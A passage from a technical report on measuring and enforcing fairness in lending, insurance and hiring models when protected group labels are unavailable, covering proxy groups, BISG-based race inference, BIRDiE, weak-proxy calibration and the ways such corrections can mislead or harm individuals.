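If that nearest point is also in the true region, the constraint succeeds, though it may reduce accuracy more than a constraint on the true groups would. If $\theta^*$ is already in the proxy region, the constraint changes nothing, even when the model is unfair to the true groups. If the model ends up in the proxy region but outside the true one, it is no further from the overlap than before, but its fairness can still get worse. If the regions do not overlap at all, the model can lose both accuracy and fairness.

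Gupta and colleagues also write that a model that is already fair to the true groups will remain so if the regions overlap, but this does not follow from their proof. Suppose a model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, and is most accurate at $(0,0)$. It is fair to the true groups when $v \le 0.5$ and to the proxy groups when $u+v \ge 2$. The regions overlap at $(2,0)$, among other points. The point in the proxy region nearest to $(0,0)$ is $(1,1)$, so the proxy constraint moves the model from a point that is fair to the true groups to one that is not. The model's distance from the overlap still falls, from 1.58 to 0.71, as the proof requires.

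They conclude that a few loose proxy constraints are safer than many strict ones. They also expect, but did not test, that proxy groups work better with simple models, which have less room to satisfy the proxy constraint without affecting the true groups.

### Penalising dependence on related features

Instead of dividing people into groups, a developer can discourage predictions from depending on features related to the protected attribute. Zhao and colleagues introduced such a method, FairRF, in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes* (2021). The developer uses common sense or expert knowledge to choose the related features. The model keeps them as inputs, so it doesn't lose all their predictive value, but training adds a penalty for their correlation with its predictions:

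$$\min_{\theta,\lambda}\; L(\theta) + \eta \sum_j \lambda_j\, \big|\operatorname{corr}(x_j, \hat{y})\big| + \beta \sum_j \lambda_j^2, \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0,\; \sum_j \lambda_j = 1.$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the ordinary loss, $x_j$ is a related feature, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training also fits the weights $\lambda_j$, and $\beta$ discourages putting all the weight on one feature.

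Training minimises the whole expression, so it gives less weight to features that correlate strongly with the predictions. If the correlation is 0.3 for district and 0.1 for bank, with $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the best weights are 0.4 for district and 0.6 for bank. The lower weight helps preserve accuracy when a related feature is a strong predictor, but it also weakens the penalty on the feature that may carry most of the group's influence.

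FairRF needs neither group labels nor the error rate of a proxy, but the developer must choose the right features without a way to check the result. Approval rates can differ between groups even when approval is uncorrelated with a feature closely related to group. Suppose North has 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, South has the reverse, and the lender approves 50 people in each district. District then has zero correlation with approval. If all 50 approvals in North go to group A, and those in South go to 10 members of group A and 40 of group B, the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. It could do this without knowing anyone's group if another input, such as the applicant's bank, separated the groups within each district.

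### Equal rates for the most probable group

Predicting each person's group from every feature and then enforcing parity between the predicted groups does not in general produce parity between the true groups. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*. Their proof gives each person the group that is most probable from all the model's inputs, so the failure can occur even with a well-trained predictor. They suspect that the result was already folklore among researchers, but they could not find a published proof.

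Their first counterexample can be written as a small table. The lender has 100 applicants from each group, and the only input is a credit score from 0 to 100.

| Credit score | Group A | Group B | Most probable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 40 | 0 | A |
| 25–50 | 40 | 0 | A |
| 50–75 | 0 | 60 | B |
| 75–100 | 20 | 40 | B |

The predicted group A contains 80 people and the predicted group B contains 120. To achieve parity, the lender approves the higher-scoring half of each, which is 40 people with scores of 25–50 in predicted group A and 60 with scores of 75–100 in predicted group B. Both predicted groups therefore have an approval rate of 50%, but the rates for the true groups are 60% for A and 40% for B. This gap arises because the predictor assigns the 20 top-scoring members of the true group A to group B, where they receive a third of that group's approvals.

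The correction can even create a disparity. Suppose the lender originally approved everyone with a score above 75 and a random half of those with scores of 25–50. The lender would then have approved 40% of each true group, so it already had parity. An analyst who compared the predicted groups would find approval rates of 25% and 50%. Approving the other 20 people with scores of 25–50 would equalise those rates and produce the 20-point gap.

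Predicted groups can also fail when a developer designs the correction with true group labels and uses predicted ones only when making decisions. In a second counterexample from Generali Lince and colleagues, one group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the other's from 50 to 100. A fair rule that uses the true groups could approve half of each group by setting the cut-off at 50 for the first and 75 for the second. However, anyone with a score above 50 is more likely to belong to the second group, so the predictor assigns them all to it and the cut-off of 75 applies. The rule then approves only 25% of the first group but still 50% of the second.

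### Keeping the probability

The most probable group discards information that would have revealed the gap. In the lender's table, a person with a score above 75 has a one-in-three chance of belonging to group A. If the lender counts each such person as a third of a member, its estimated approval rate for group A is

$$\frac{40 \times 1 + 60 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{80 \times 1 + 60 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{60}{100},$$

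which is exactly the true rate. The same calculation gives 40% for group B. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, prove that this always works for demographic parity if the proxy is the exact probability of membership given all the model's inputs. BISG probabilities lack this guarantee when the model has inputs other than surname and address.

Error rates are harder because they depend on outcomes as well as features. The exact probability is enough if, among people with the same features, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The earlier lending example would violate this condition, because applicants in group B repaid more often than applicants in group A with equally short credit histories.

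Diana and colleagues therefore train a proxy to satisfy a more direct requirement. For each model $h$ that a developer might choose, it should give the right error rate for each group:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[z\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\ne y]\big]}{\mathbb{E}[z]} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{z}(x)\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\ne y]\big]}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{z}(x)]}.$$

Here $z$ is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, $\hat{z}(x)$ is the proxy's estimate, and $\mathbb{1}[h(x)\ne y]$ is 1 when the model is wrong. If 30 of the people the model misclassifies belong to the group, the proxy's values for everyone it misclassifies should add up to about 30, but they need not identify which 30 people are members. A proxy that is unbiased in this way across many sets of people is called multiaccurate, and it can exist even when individual membership is hard to predict.

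To train the proxy, an algorithm repeatedly searches for the candidate model whose errors expose the largest bias and adjusts the proxy to reduce it. Whoever trains the proxy needs group labels, features and, in the main version, outcomes from the kinds of task the proxy is for. The lender would then need only the finished proxy. If the error rate measured with the proxy is within $\alpha$ of the true rate for each group, the measured gap between groups is within $2\alpha$ of the true gap.

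Diana and colleagues tested the method on New York state census data, with tasks such as predicting income, employment and health insurance. They compared their proxy with the true labels and with an ordinary yes-or-no prediction of group membership. When they predicted income with race as the group, using their proxy instead of the true labels raised the gap in error rates by about 0.3 points and the overall error rate by about 1 point. With age as the group, their proxy did almost as well as the true labels and could nearly eliminate the gap, while the yes-or-no prediction left a gap of at least 1 point. The gaps were small from the start. Even under the loosest constraint, the gap between races in the training data was only about 2.5 points.

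The proxy failed on some other tasks, but each failure was detectable during training. An ordinary regression that predicted a probability also worked well on many tasks without the multiaccuracy requirement. Diana and colleagues warn that a proxy can stop working if the lender's applicants differ from the people in the labelled data, and that the lender might not notice. They recommend proxies only when the real labels are impossible to collect.

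Generali Lince and colleagues' own method, FAUST, also uses probabilities. It adjusts a numerical prediction based on the prediction's original value and the estimated probability of group membership. Estimating those probabilities requires data on people whose groups are known, and the method covers demographic parity between two groups. On records of law students and US communities, FAUST achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and parity than a correction based on the predicted group.

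### Guarantees from misassignment rates

Suppose the lender has only a district or a yes-or-no prediction for each applicant, but knows how often it is wrong. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) shows how much unfairness can remain after a developer enforces parity between such proxy groups. If each proxy group is the same size as the true group it represents, and a share $\gamma$ of the true group is in the wrong proxy group, the true group's approval rate can differ from the overall rate by at most $\gamma$. In the example with 50 approvals in each district, 10% of each group lived in the other group's district. The true rates were 60% and 40%, each exactly 10 points from the overall 50%, so the bound cannot be tighter.

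Wang and colleagues then propose methods to guarantee fairness for the true groups. The first applies distributionally robust optimisation to the constraint instead of the loss. It requires fairness for every population that differs from a proxy group by no more than $\gamma$. The developer needs only an upper limit on $\gamma$ for each group, which might come from census data or from a sample with both true and proxy labels.

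This guarantee can be too cautious to be useful. Suppose the lender wants each group's approval rate to be within 5 points of the overall rate, but 10% of each group may be in the wrong proxy group. Even if both proxy groups have the same approval rate, the method has to allow for true rates up to 10 points higher or lower, so only a model that approves everyone or nobody is certain to pass.

Their second method uses more detailed information, namely the probability that someone in each proxy group belongs to each true group. A small dataset with both proxy and true labels is enough to estimate these probabilities, even if it lacks the model's features and outcomes. The proxy groups can even be a different kind of category from the true groups, such as country of residence in place of the language spoken at home. The method requires the model to be fair under every way of distributing true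 group membership among approved and rejected people that fits these probabilities. In two case studies, both methods met the fairness goals for the true groups on average, while enforcing the goals only on the proxy groups did not.

For equalized odds, the kinds of mistakes a group predictor makes matter as well as how many it makes. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, calculate the largest true gap consistent with the predictor's errors in each direction. The method needs one dataset with features and group labels and another with features and outcomes, but no single dataset needs all three. It also requires the predictor to be fairly accurate, in a sense the developer can check.

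Suppose 500 of the lender's applicants would repay. The predictor puts 250 of them in group A and 250 in group B, and its only mistake is to put 40 members of group B in group A. The lender approves 200 of the 250 in each predicted group, so both have an approval rate of 80%. But all 40 misassigned people could be among the 50 it refused in predicted group A. The true rates would then be 200 out of 210 for group A and 200 out of 290 for group B, a gap of 26 points.

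The lender can reduce this worst case by approving only 180 people from the predicted group A. If it refused all 40 misassigned people, the gap would be 17 points in group A's favour, and if it approved them all, the gap would be 16 points in group B's favour. Unequal rates between the predicted groups therefore give a smaller worst-case gap than equal rates. Bharti and colleagues prove that equal rates are optimal when the predictor makes the two kinds of mistake equally often, and they give a method for finding the best rates when it does not.

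Bharti and colleagues tested the method on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, using a model that predicted patients' sex from the images with an error rate of 2.3%. Their correction lowered the largest possible gap in true-positive rates between men and women from about 10 percentage points to 6. But the actual gap was smaller when they equalised the rates for the predicted sexes instead. They respond that a developer without the true labels could not know this and can rely only on the largest possible gap.

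In *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025) later extended the approach from parity to checking whether a model's scores are too high or too low for each group. Here multiaccuracy applies to the lender's model instead of the proxy, and requires the average score error to be small in every group. Multicalibration also requires this at each score level, so that in every group, about 70% of the people with a score of 70% repay. Under either requirement, groups with different repayment rates can still have different approval rates.

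The bound for multiaccuracy needs only the proxy's overall error rate, $\operatorname{err}(\hat{g})$, and the model's mean squared error, $\operatorname{MSE}(f)$:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[g\,(f-Y)]\big| \le \big|\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}\,(f-Y)]\big| + \min\Big(\operatorname{err}(\hat{g}),\, \sqrt{\operatorname{MSE}(f)\operatorname{err}(\hat{g})}\Big).$$

Here $g$ is 1 for members of the true group and 0 for others, $\hat{g}$ is the same for the proxy group, $f$ is the model's score and $Y$ is the outcome. If the proxy is wrong about 4% of people and the model's mean squared error is 0.16, the last term is 0.04. Lowering the model's error to 0.01 would reduce the term to 0.02. Whoever builds the proxy needs group labels to measure its error rate, but the model's developer does not. The bound for multicalibration has the same form.

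Bharti and colleagues lowered the multicalibration bound by recalibrating decision-tree models on the proxy groups. The bound fell from 0.21 to 0.13 for predicting income in California, from 0.25 to 0.09 for public health insurance, and from 0.42 to 0.13 for a chest X-ray diagnosis.

These bounds are much weaker for small groups than they appear, because they average over the whole population. If a group makes up 3% of people and every member's score is 0.2 too low, the group adds only 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 to the average. Even the worst possible scores would add at most 0.03, so a bound of 0.13 places no limit on errors for any group smaller than 13% of the population. The proxy's error rate can mislead in the same way. In the income data, the proxy for Black women was wrong about only 2.7% of people, but Black women make up roughly 3% of Californians, so a proxy that never identified any of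 them would have had about the same error rate.

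## Measuring disparities with inferred group membership

An auditor who only wants to measure a disparity, not to enforce fairness between proxy groups, doesn't need to change the lender's model. The auditor needs the average outcome for each group, and can estimate it using the probability that each person belongs to that group. In the US, the usual method for estimating race is BISG, which comes from health care research. Regulators used it in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally Bank. BISG is easy to calculate, but even fairly accurate estimates of people's race can give a badly wrong estimate of a racial gap, in either direction.

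### How BISG and BIFSG work

BISG starts with a census table of surnames, which gives the share of people with each surname who belong to each racial or ethnic group. It then adjusts these shares for where the person lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give a formula equivalent to

$$P(G=k \mid s, d) = \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_k = P(G=k \mid s) \times P(d \mid G=k).$$

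Here $P(G=k \mid s)$ is the share of people with surname $s$ who belong to group $k$, and $P(d \mid G=k)$ is the share of all members of group $k$ who live in area $d$. BISG multiplies the two shares for each group, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to 1. The invented figures below are for one applicant.

| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
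| People with this surname | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Living in this neighbourhood, per 100,000 of the group | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 2.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| BISG probability | 78% | 18% | 4% |

The surname alone leaves the applicant's race almost evenly balanced, and the neighbourhood raises the probability of being Black to 78%.

Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) multiplies each product by $P(f \mid G=k)$, the share of group $k$ with first name $f$. If 3 in 1,000 white people have the applicant's first name, compared with 1 in 1,000 Black or Hispanic people, the probability that the applicant is Black falls to 58%. But when Osoba and colleagues compared both methods with LinkedIn's voluntary survey, adding first names did not meaningfully improve the estimates. Leaving out location slightly improved the average fit but gave worse estimates for smaller groups.

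Multiplying the figures is valid only if surname and location are independent within each group. For example, knowing that a white person is named Smith should not help the auditor predict where they live. This assumption does not hold exactly, because relatives often share a surname and live near one another. Broad categories cause a similar problem. In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern US.

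McCartan and colleagues tested BISG on a million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. The most probable group was correct for 76% of them using the voter's county as the location, and for 80% using the census block. These figures are only about 5 and 9 percentage points better than classifying everyone as white, since about 71% of the voters were white.

### Why random errors shrink a gap

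Two common methods turn these probabilities into an estimate of a gap. Thresholding assigns each person to a group if the probability is high enough, then compares the groups' average outcomes. Weighting keeps the probabilities, so the applicant in the table counts as 0.78 of a Black applicant and 0.18 of a white one.

Suppose an auditor uses thresholding on the car lender's applicants. Of the people classed as Black, 80% are Black. Of those classed as white, 5% are Black, and everyone else is white. The lender approves 70% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants, a true gap of 10 points. If misclassified people have the same approval rate as the rest of their own group, the auditor finds these rates:

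$$\text{classed as Black: } 0.80 \times 60\% + 0.20 \times 70\% = 62\%$$

$$\text{classed as white: } 0.05 \times 60\% + 0.95 \times 70\% = 69.5\%$$

The measured gap is 7.5 points. As with the car lender's districts, mixing the groups multiplies the true gap by the difference between the two shares, here 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. Adding more applicants makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

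### Why errors can also widen a gap

The calculation changes if the people an auditor misclassifies have unusual outcomes for their group. Location makes this likely because it affects both a person's inferred race and their chance of approval. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The advantaged group makes up 70% of the high-income neighbourhood and 30% of the low-income one. A lender approves everyone in the first and nobody in the second, so the true gap between groups is 70% − 30% = 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group in their neighbourhood measures a gap of 100 points. The 30 disadvantaged people in the high-income neighbourhood all get loans, but the auditor counts them as advantaged.

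In their second example, the lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. In the high-income area, it approves 80% of the disadvantaged group and 70% of other applicants. In the low-income area, it approves 30% and 20%. The table compares both examples with the two car lenders from the start of this report, each of which had a true gap of 18 points.

| Lender's policy | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
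|---|---|---|---|
| Approves by neighbourhood income alone | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours the disadvantaged group within neighbourhoods | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Approves 60% in North and 30% in South | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| Favours group A equally in both districts | 18 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Weighting is exact when people with the same proxy features have the same chance of approval, whatever their group. Otherwise it is wrong by an amount that depends only on differences between groups within each location. As the sample grows, the error in group $u$'s estimated average approaches

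$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbb{1}[G=u],\, \hat{Y} \mid Z)\big]}{P(G=u)},$$

where $Z$ stands for the proxy features and $\hat{Y}$ for the decision. The covariance is positive where members of the group do better than other people with the same proxy features. If a lender treats Black applicants worse than white applicants with the same surnames and addresses, weighting understates the gap. This is the kind of discrimination an auditor would most want to find.

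Differences within locations and differences between them both affect thresholding, and they can push its estimate in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues tested thresholding and weighting on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which recorded each applicant's race. They inferred race from the census tract alone because the public data omit surnames. For Black and Hispanic applicants compared with white ones, thresholding overstated the gap in approvals. Weighting understated it because most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who lived in more mixed areas, the weighting estimate was only slightly too low, and the thresholding estimate could be too high or too low.

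Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left unclassified from 6.5% to 63%. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low threshold is better. The lower threshold did well on these data because two opposite errors partly cancelled out, and an auditor without race labels cannot know whether that will happen again.

### Regression audits of insurance prices

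Auditors often use regression to compare groups while adjusting for legitimate pricing factors, an approach that some US insurance regulators are considering. Xin and colleagues studied what happens when the regression uses inferred race in place of reported race. They show that each group's estimated effect becomes a mixture of the true effects:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{\beta}_j] = \frac{1}{\tilde{n}_j} \sum_k n_{k \to j}\, \beta_k.$$

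Here $\beta_k$ is the true effect for group $k$, $n_{k \to j}$ is the number of group $k$ members the method classifies as group $j$, and $\tilde{n}_j$ is the total number it classifies as group $j$.

They tested this on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They assigned each voter the average monthly premium for a driver of the same postcode, age and gender with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. The researchers then used BIFSG to place each voter in the most probable group. Of the voters classed as Black, 73.9% had reported being Black, compared with 10.7% of those classed as white. The method classed about a third of all Black voters as white.

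The table shows how many more dollars per month each group paid than white voters. The adjusted columns account for age, gender and the postcode's income, poverty and unemployment.

| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | BIFSG | Reported race, adjusted | BIFSG, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
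| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

For the "mixing alone" column, Xin and colleagues replaced each person's premium with the average for their reported race, so misclassification could no longer be related to price within a group. The average premium was then $2.08 above the true white average for people classed as Black and $0.37 above it for people classed as white. The $1.71 difference is 64% of the true gap.

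With the actual premiums, BIFSG instead overstated the gap for Black voters by 29%, and by 31% after adjustment. Its errors depended on where people lived. For every 100 Black voters a postcode had beyond the number predicted from its size, BIFSG classed about 122 more voters as Black. (The paper's printed definition gives this difference the opposite sign, but only this reading fits its totals.) White people in mostly Black postcodes were therefore more likely to be classed as Black, and the higher premiums in those postcodes widened the estimated gap.

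The data exaggerate this effect, because the premiums are averages that can differ by race within a postcode only through age and gender. They resemble the approvals of the lender that decides by district alone, where thresholding overstated the gap and weighting measured it exactly. Weighting should therefore have done much better here, but Xin and colleagues did not test it. Insurers' individual prices could also vary by race within postcodes, which would push the error the other way. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the adjusted BIFSG results were close to those based on reported race.

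### Reporting a range

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, argue that an auditor who has to infer race should not report a single figure for the disparity. The auditor must combine the lender's records, which contain decisions and proxy features, with census data, which contain proxy features and race. Because individuals can't be matched across the two datasets, many different disparities usually fit both equally well.

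The remedy is to calculate the smallest and largest of these gaps. Suppose a share $p$ of the people with certain proxy features get loans, and a share $q$ belong to group A. The share who both get loans and belong to group A must then satisfy

$$\max(0,\, p+q-1) \;\le\; P(\hat{Y}=1,\, G=A \mid Z) \;\le\; \min(p,\, q).$$

The lender approves 60 of the 100 applicants in North and 30 of the 100 in South. North has 80 applicants from group A, so between 40 and 60 of its loans go to that group. South has 20, so between 0 and 20 of its loans do. Group A therefore receives between 40 and 80 of the 90 loans. Each group has 100 applicants in total, so the gap in approval rates could be anything from 10 points in group B's favour to 70 points in group A's favour, and we can't tell which group has the higher approval rate.

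Better proxy features narrow the range of possible gaps. If North were 95% group A and South 95% group B, the same approvals would imply a gap of 20 to 40 points. The auditor could then be sure that group A had the higher approval rate without assuming anything about how the lender treats neighbours from different groups.

The calculation still requires the proxy features to relate to race in the same way among the lender's applicants as in the census data. Kallus and colleagues extended it to equal opportunity, which requires the lender's records to show who would have repaid. They applied their methods to mortgage decisions and to doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. In both cases, stronger proxies or additional assumptions narrowed the range.

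### Using surnames as an instrument

BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation) produces a single figure by relying on a different assumption from the one used in weighting. McCartan and colleagues assume that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Any difference in outcomes between surnames in a neighbourhood must then come from the different racial mix of the people who have them. Statisticians call a variable used this way an instrument.

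Suppose a neighbourhood has equal numbers of applicants with two surnames. With the first surname, 90% of people are Black and the lender approves 52%. With the second, 20% are Black and it approves 66%. Everyone else is white. If $b$ and $w$ are the approval rates for Black and white applicants,

$$0.9b + 0.1w = 52\%, \qquad 0.2b + 0.8w = 66\%.$$

The solution is $b = 50\%$ and $w = 70\%$, a gap of 20 points. Weighting would give 54.5% and 64.4%, a gap of 9.9 points.

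Real data contain thousands of surnames, and solving such equations directly can produce rates below 0% or above 100%. BIRDiE therefore fits a statistical model that keeps every rate within those limits. It alternates between updating each person's race probabilities, using their outcome as well as their name and address, and re-estimating the outcome rates for each race. One version also shares information between areas, which helps where an area has few members of a group.

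McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats.

| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Weighting | 24.1 |
| Thresholding | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE, separate estimates for each area | 47.9 |
| BIRDiE, sharing information between areas | 48.5 |
| True gap | 54.6 |

All three methods used the same BISG probabilities, so most of weighting's error came from how it used them. More precise addresses improved the results only slightly. McCartan and colleagues also applied BIRDiE to US tax records, which do not include race. They estimated that Black and Hispanic taxpayers were much less likely than white and Asian taxpayers to claim the mortgage interest deduction, and that differences in home ownership could not fully explain the gap.

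BIRDiE's assumption fails if decision-makers respond to the name itself. For example, a manager who sees only job applicants' names and addresses may discriminate by surname. Weighting would then be the better method, because applicants with the same name and address look the same to the manager. The assumption also fails if surnames indicate national origins that affect the outcome within a broad racial group. An auditor can partly allow for this by sorting surnames into finer ethnic groups and checking whether the estimate changes. But the data cannot show which method's assumption is correct, so the auditor has to know how the decisions were made.

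Location cannot serve as an instrument in the same way, because it often affects loan approval directly. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes two ways to deal with this. An auditor can let approval rates vary by area, as BIRDiE does, or infer race from surname alone, which makes the estimate less precise.

BISG is also limited by its dependence on US census tables. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the table of surname frequencies by group with lists of names typical of each group. This method did as well as standard BISG on voter records from Florida and North Carolina. The paper also uses it with BIRDiE to study religious sects in Lebanon.

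### Calibrating weak proxies

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, correct a measured gap by estimating how often the proxies are wrong. Their method needs no group labels. It needs three proxies that do better than guessing and that have the same error rates but make their mistakes independently. The pattern of agreement between them then reveals those error rates:

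$$P(\hat{G}_1=a,\, \hat{G}_2=b,\, \hat{G}_3=c) = \sum_g P(G=g)\, T_{ga}\, T_{gb}\, T_{gc}.$$

Here $T_{ga}$ is the probability that a proxy labels a member of group $g$ as $a$. The auditor counts how often each combination of labels occurs and solves for the error rates and group sizes.

For example, if two groups are the same size and each proxy is right 70% of the time, all three proxies agree on 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of people. Proxies that guessed at random would agree on 25%. An auditor who finds 37% agreement can therefore infer 70% accuracy. If the proxies' mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the measured gap is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the true one, so a measured gap of 4 points implies a true gap of 10 points. Zhu and colleagues can also estimate separate error rates for approved and rejected people, which allows for mistakes related to the decision.

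Independence between the proxies is the hardest requirement to meet. Three copies of the same proxy would always agree, so the method would treat them as error-free and make no correction.

On COMPAS, Zhu and colleagues used three classifiers that infer race from names, with an average accuracy of 69%. Across seven models that predicted reoffending, using the proxies directly misstated the racial gap in predictions by 41% to 51% of its true size, and weighting misstated it by 58% to 67%. Calibration with one set of error rates reduced the error to between 11% and 31%, even though classifiers that all rely on names probably share some mistakes. Calibration with separate error rates for each prediction was less reliable, and for two of the models it was slightly worse than no calibration.

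Their second test, on CelebA, used a classifier that infers gender from photographs. They added noise to weaken it and used its noisy output to simulate the other two proxies, so the proxies in this test came closer to meeting the independence requirement than real ones would. At 58% accuracy, using the proxies directly misstated the gap between men and women by 78%, while the two kinds of calibration misstated it by 9% and 20%. At 82% accuracy, using the proxies directly was off by only 7%, and calibrating with one set of error rates was worse, at 21%. Zhu and colleagues recommend their method when proxies are wrong at least 15% of the time or the true gap is at least 10 points.

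They also argue that inaccurate proxies protect privacy, because nobody can be confident that an individual's label is right. If a proxy mislabels each person with 40% probability, a true member is at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as a non-member to get the group's label. In differential privacy, a standard way to measure how much a result reveals about one person, this ratio corresponds to a value of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, where lower values mean more privacy.

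The claim holds for one proxy whose errors are spread evenly, but the method uses three proxies. If two groups are the same size, one such label raises the probability that someone belongs to a group from 50% to 60%, and three independent labels that agree raise it to 77%. Low average accuracy is not enough either, because a name classifier that is 69% accurate overall can be almost certain about people with distinctive names. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding random noise in such cases.

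### Systems in use

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse compares how often hosts accept booking requests from guests of different races. According to Osoba and colleagues, an outside organisation estimates the guests' race so that Airbnb does not have to, and the data are grouped so that each person's details match those of several others. The acceptance rates can show that one group's requests succeed less often, but not why. Meta uses BISG to check whether its advertising system delivers adverts fairly across racial groups, and adds noise to the totals to protect individuals' privacy.

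Osoba and colleagues built LinkedIn's system, which uses BISG with weighting and keeps the inputs encrypted. One team holds the race probabilities and another holds the results of the ranking system under test. The two teams encrypt members' identifiers with both of their keys, which lets them match records without seeing whose they are. The first team multiplies the encrypted results by the race probabilities and adds them up for each group, and the second decrypts only the totals. Where members have answered the voluntary race survey, the system uses their answers but randomly changes about 5% of them. It also blurs very confident BISG estimates, so that nobody can tell which records came from the survey.

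Osoba and colleagues report two measurements. In one, they compared members who were next to each other in a system's rankings. If members of one group usually turn out to be more relevant than the members of another group ranked just above them, the system may be favouring the other group. To have enough pairs, the team combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared them with everyone else. They found no significant disparity in the top six ranks, although combining the groups could hide a disparity that affected only one of them. They also compared the quality of recommendations that members of six racial groups received, and again found no significant difference.

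These results are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they may seem. Many members have names and addresses that fit several groups, and Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this shrinks the measured gaps. In the North Carolina test, weighting recovered only 44% of the true gap in party registration. LinkedIn's margins of error also don't account for errors in the BISG estimates.

The rule for declaring a disparity is also strict, because it requires that the groups' confidence intervals not overlap. For two independent estimates with equal margins of error, the 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the difference is about 1.4 times the minimum needed for significance in a direct test.

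The team checked the encrypted calculation on artificial data with known answers, and the results were accurate to within 0.0003. This confirms that encryption does not distort the arithmetic. The check could not reveal errors caused by BISG, however, because race probabilities in the artificial data were independent of outcomes. The system also excludes members outside the US and in some states with stricter privacy laws. In the recommendation test, every group's score was below 80% of the average for the full test data, which suggests that the members the system could measure differed from the rest.

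## How corrections that work through proxies harm people within groups

A correction that closes the gap between two groups can still make some members of the disadvantaged group worse off. The car lender that approves 60% of applicants in North and 30% in South can reach parity by approving 45% in both districts. Group B's approvals then rise from 36 to 45 out of 100, but approvals among its 20 members in North fall from 12 to 9. In South, three more members of group A get loans because most of their neighbours belong to group B.

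The same thing can happen when a developer uses group labels in training but the finished model does not receive them, as with adversarial debiasing. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) calls such methods disparate learning processes and argues that they bring back unequal treatment through proxy features and distribute the benefits of that treatment badly.

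### Hiring by hair length

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 2,000 artificial job applicants. Past employers had hired on work experience alone. Men had 11 years of it on average and women had 5, so employers had hired men at a much higher rate. Women's hair was more than twice as long on average, but this had played no part in hiring. (The printed formulas give more experience to the group with longer hair, which contradicts the rest of the paper and is presumably a misprint.)

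The researchers then trained a model with a method that Bilal Zafar and colleagues published in 2017. It uses group labels during training to limit the correlation between gender and the model's scores. The finished model's only inputs were experience and hair length. It nearly equalised the hiring rates by rewarding long hair, and the women's rate was about 105% of the men's. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience, whom past employers would have hired. It also hired several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

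Experience alone could not close the gap, because more men than women pass any useful cut-off. Hair length was the only other input, and it correlated with gender, so the training method used it.

A woman rejected for her short hair has a complaint even if the employer hires men and women at equal rates. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, point out that parity measures compare only the groups someone has chosen in advance, so an employer could satisfy them while judging staff by height or weight. Parity measures also miss complaints that do not depend on how other people fare. For example, a judge who denies parole to every defendant, regardless of the facts, treats all groups equally.

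### Graduate admissions

Lipton and colleagues tested the method on the records of about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme at a large US university over 11 years. Faculty reviewers had marked each applicant as above the bar or not. Men and women were admitted at almost the same rate, so the researchers added bias by relabelling 25% of the admitted women as rejected. They trained models on half of the records and tested them on the other half.

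The models received features such as country of origin, research interests and test scores, but not gender. These features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, the constrained model tended to reject borderline applicants whose features were more typical of men and admit those whose features were more typical of women. It rejected 43 people whom the ordinary model would have admitted, and 5 of them were women. Many of the people who benefited were men with features more typical of women.

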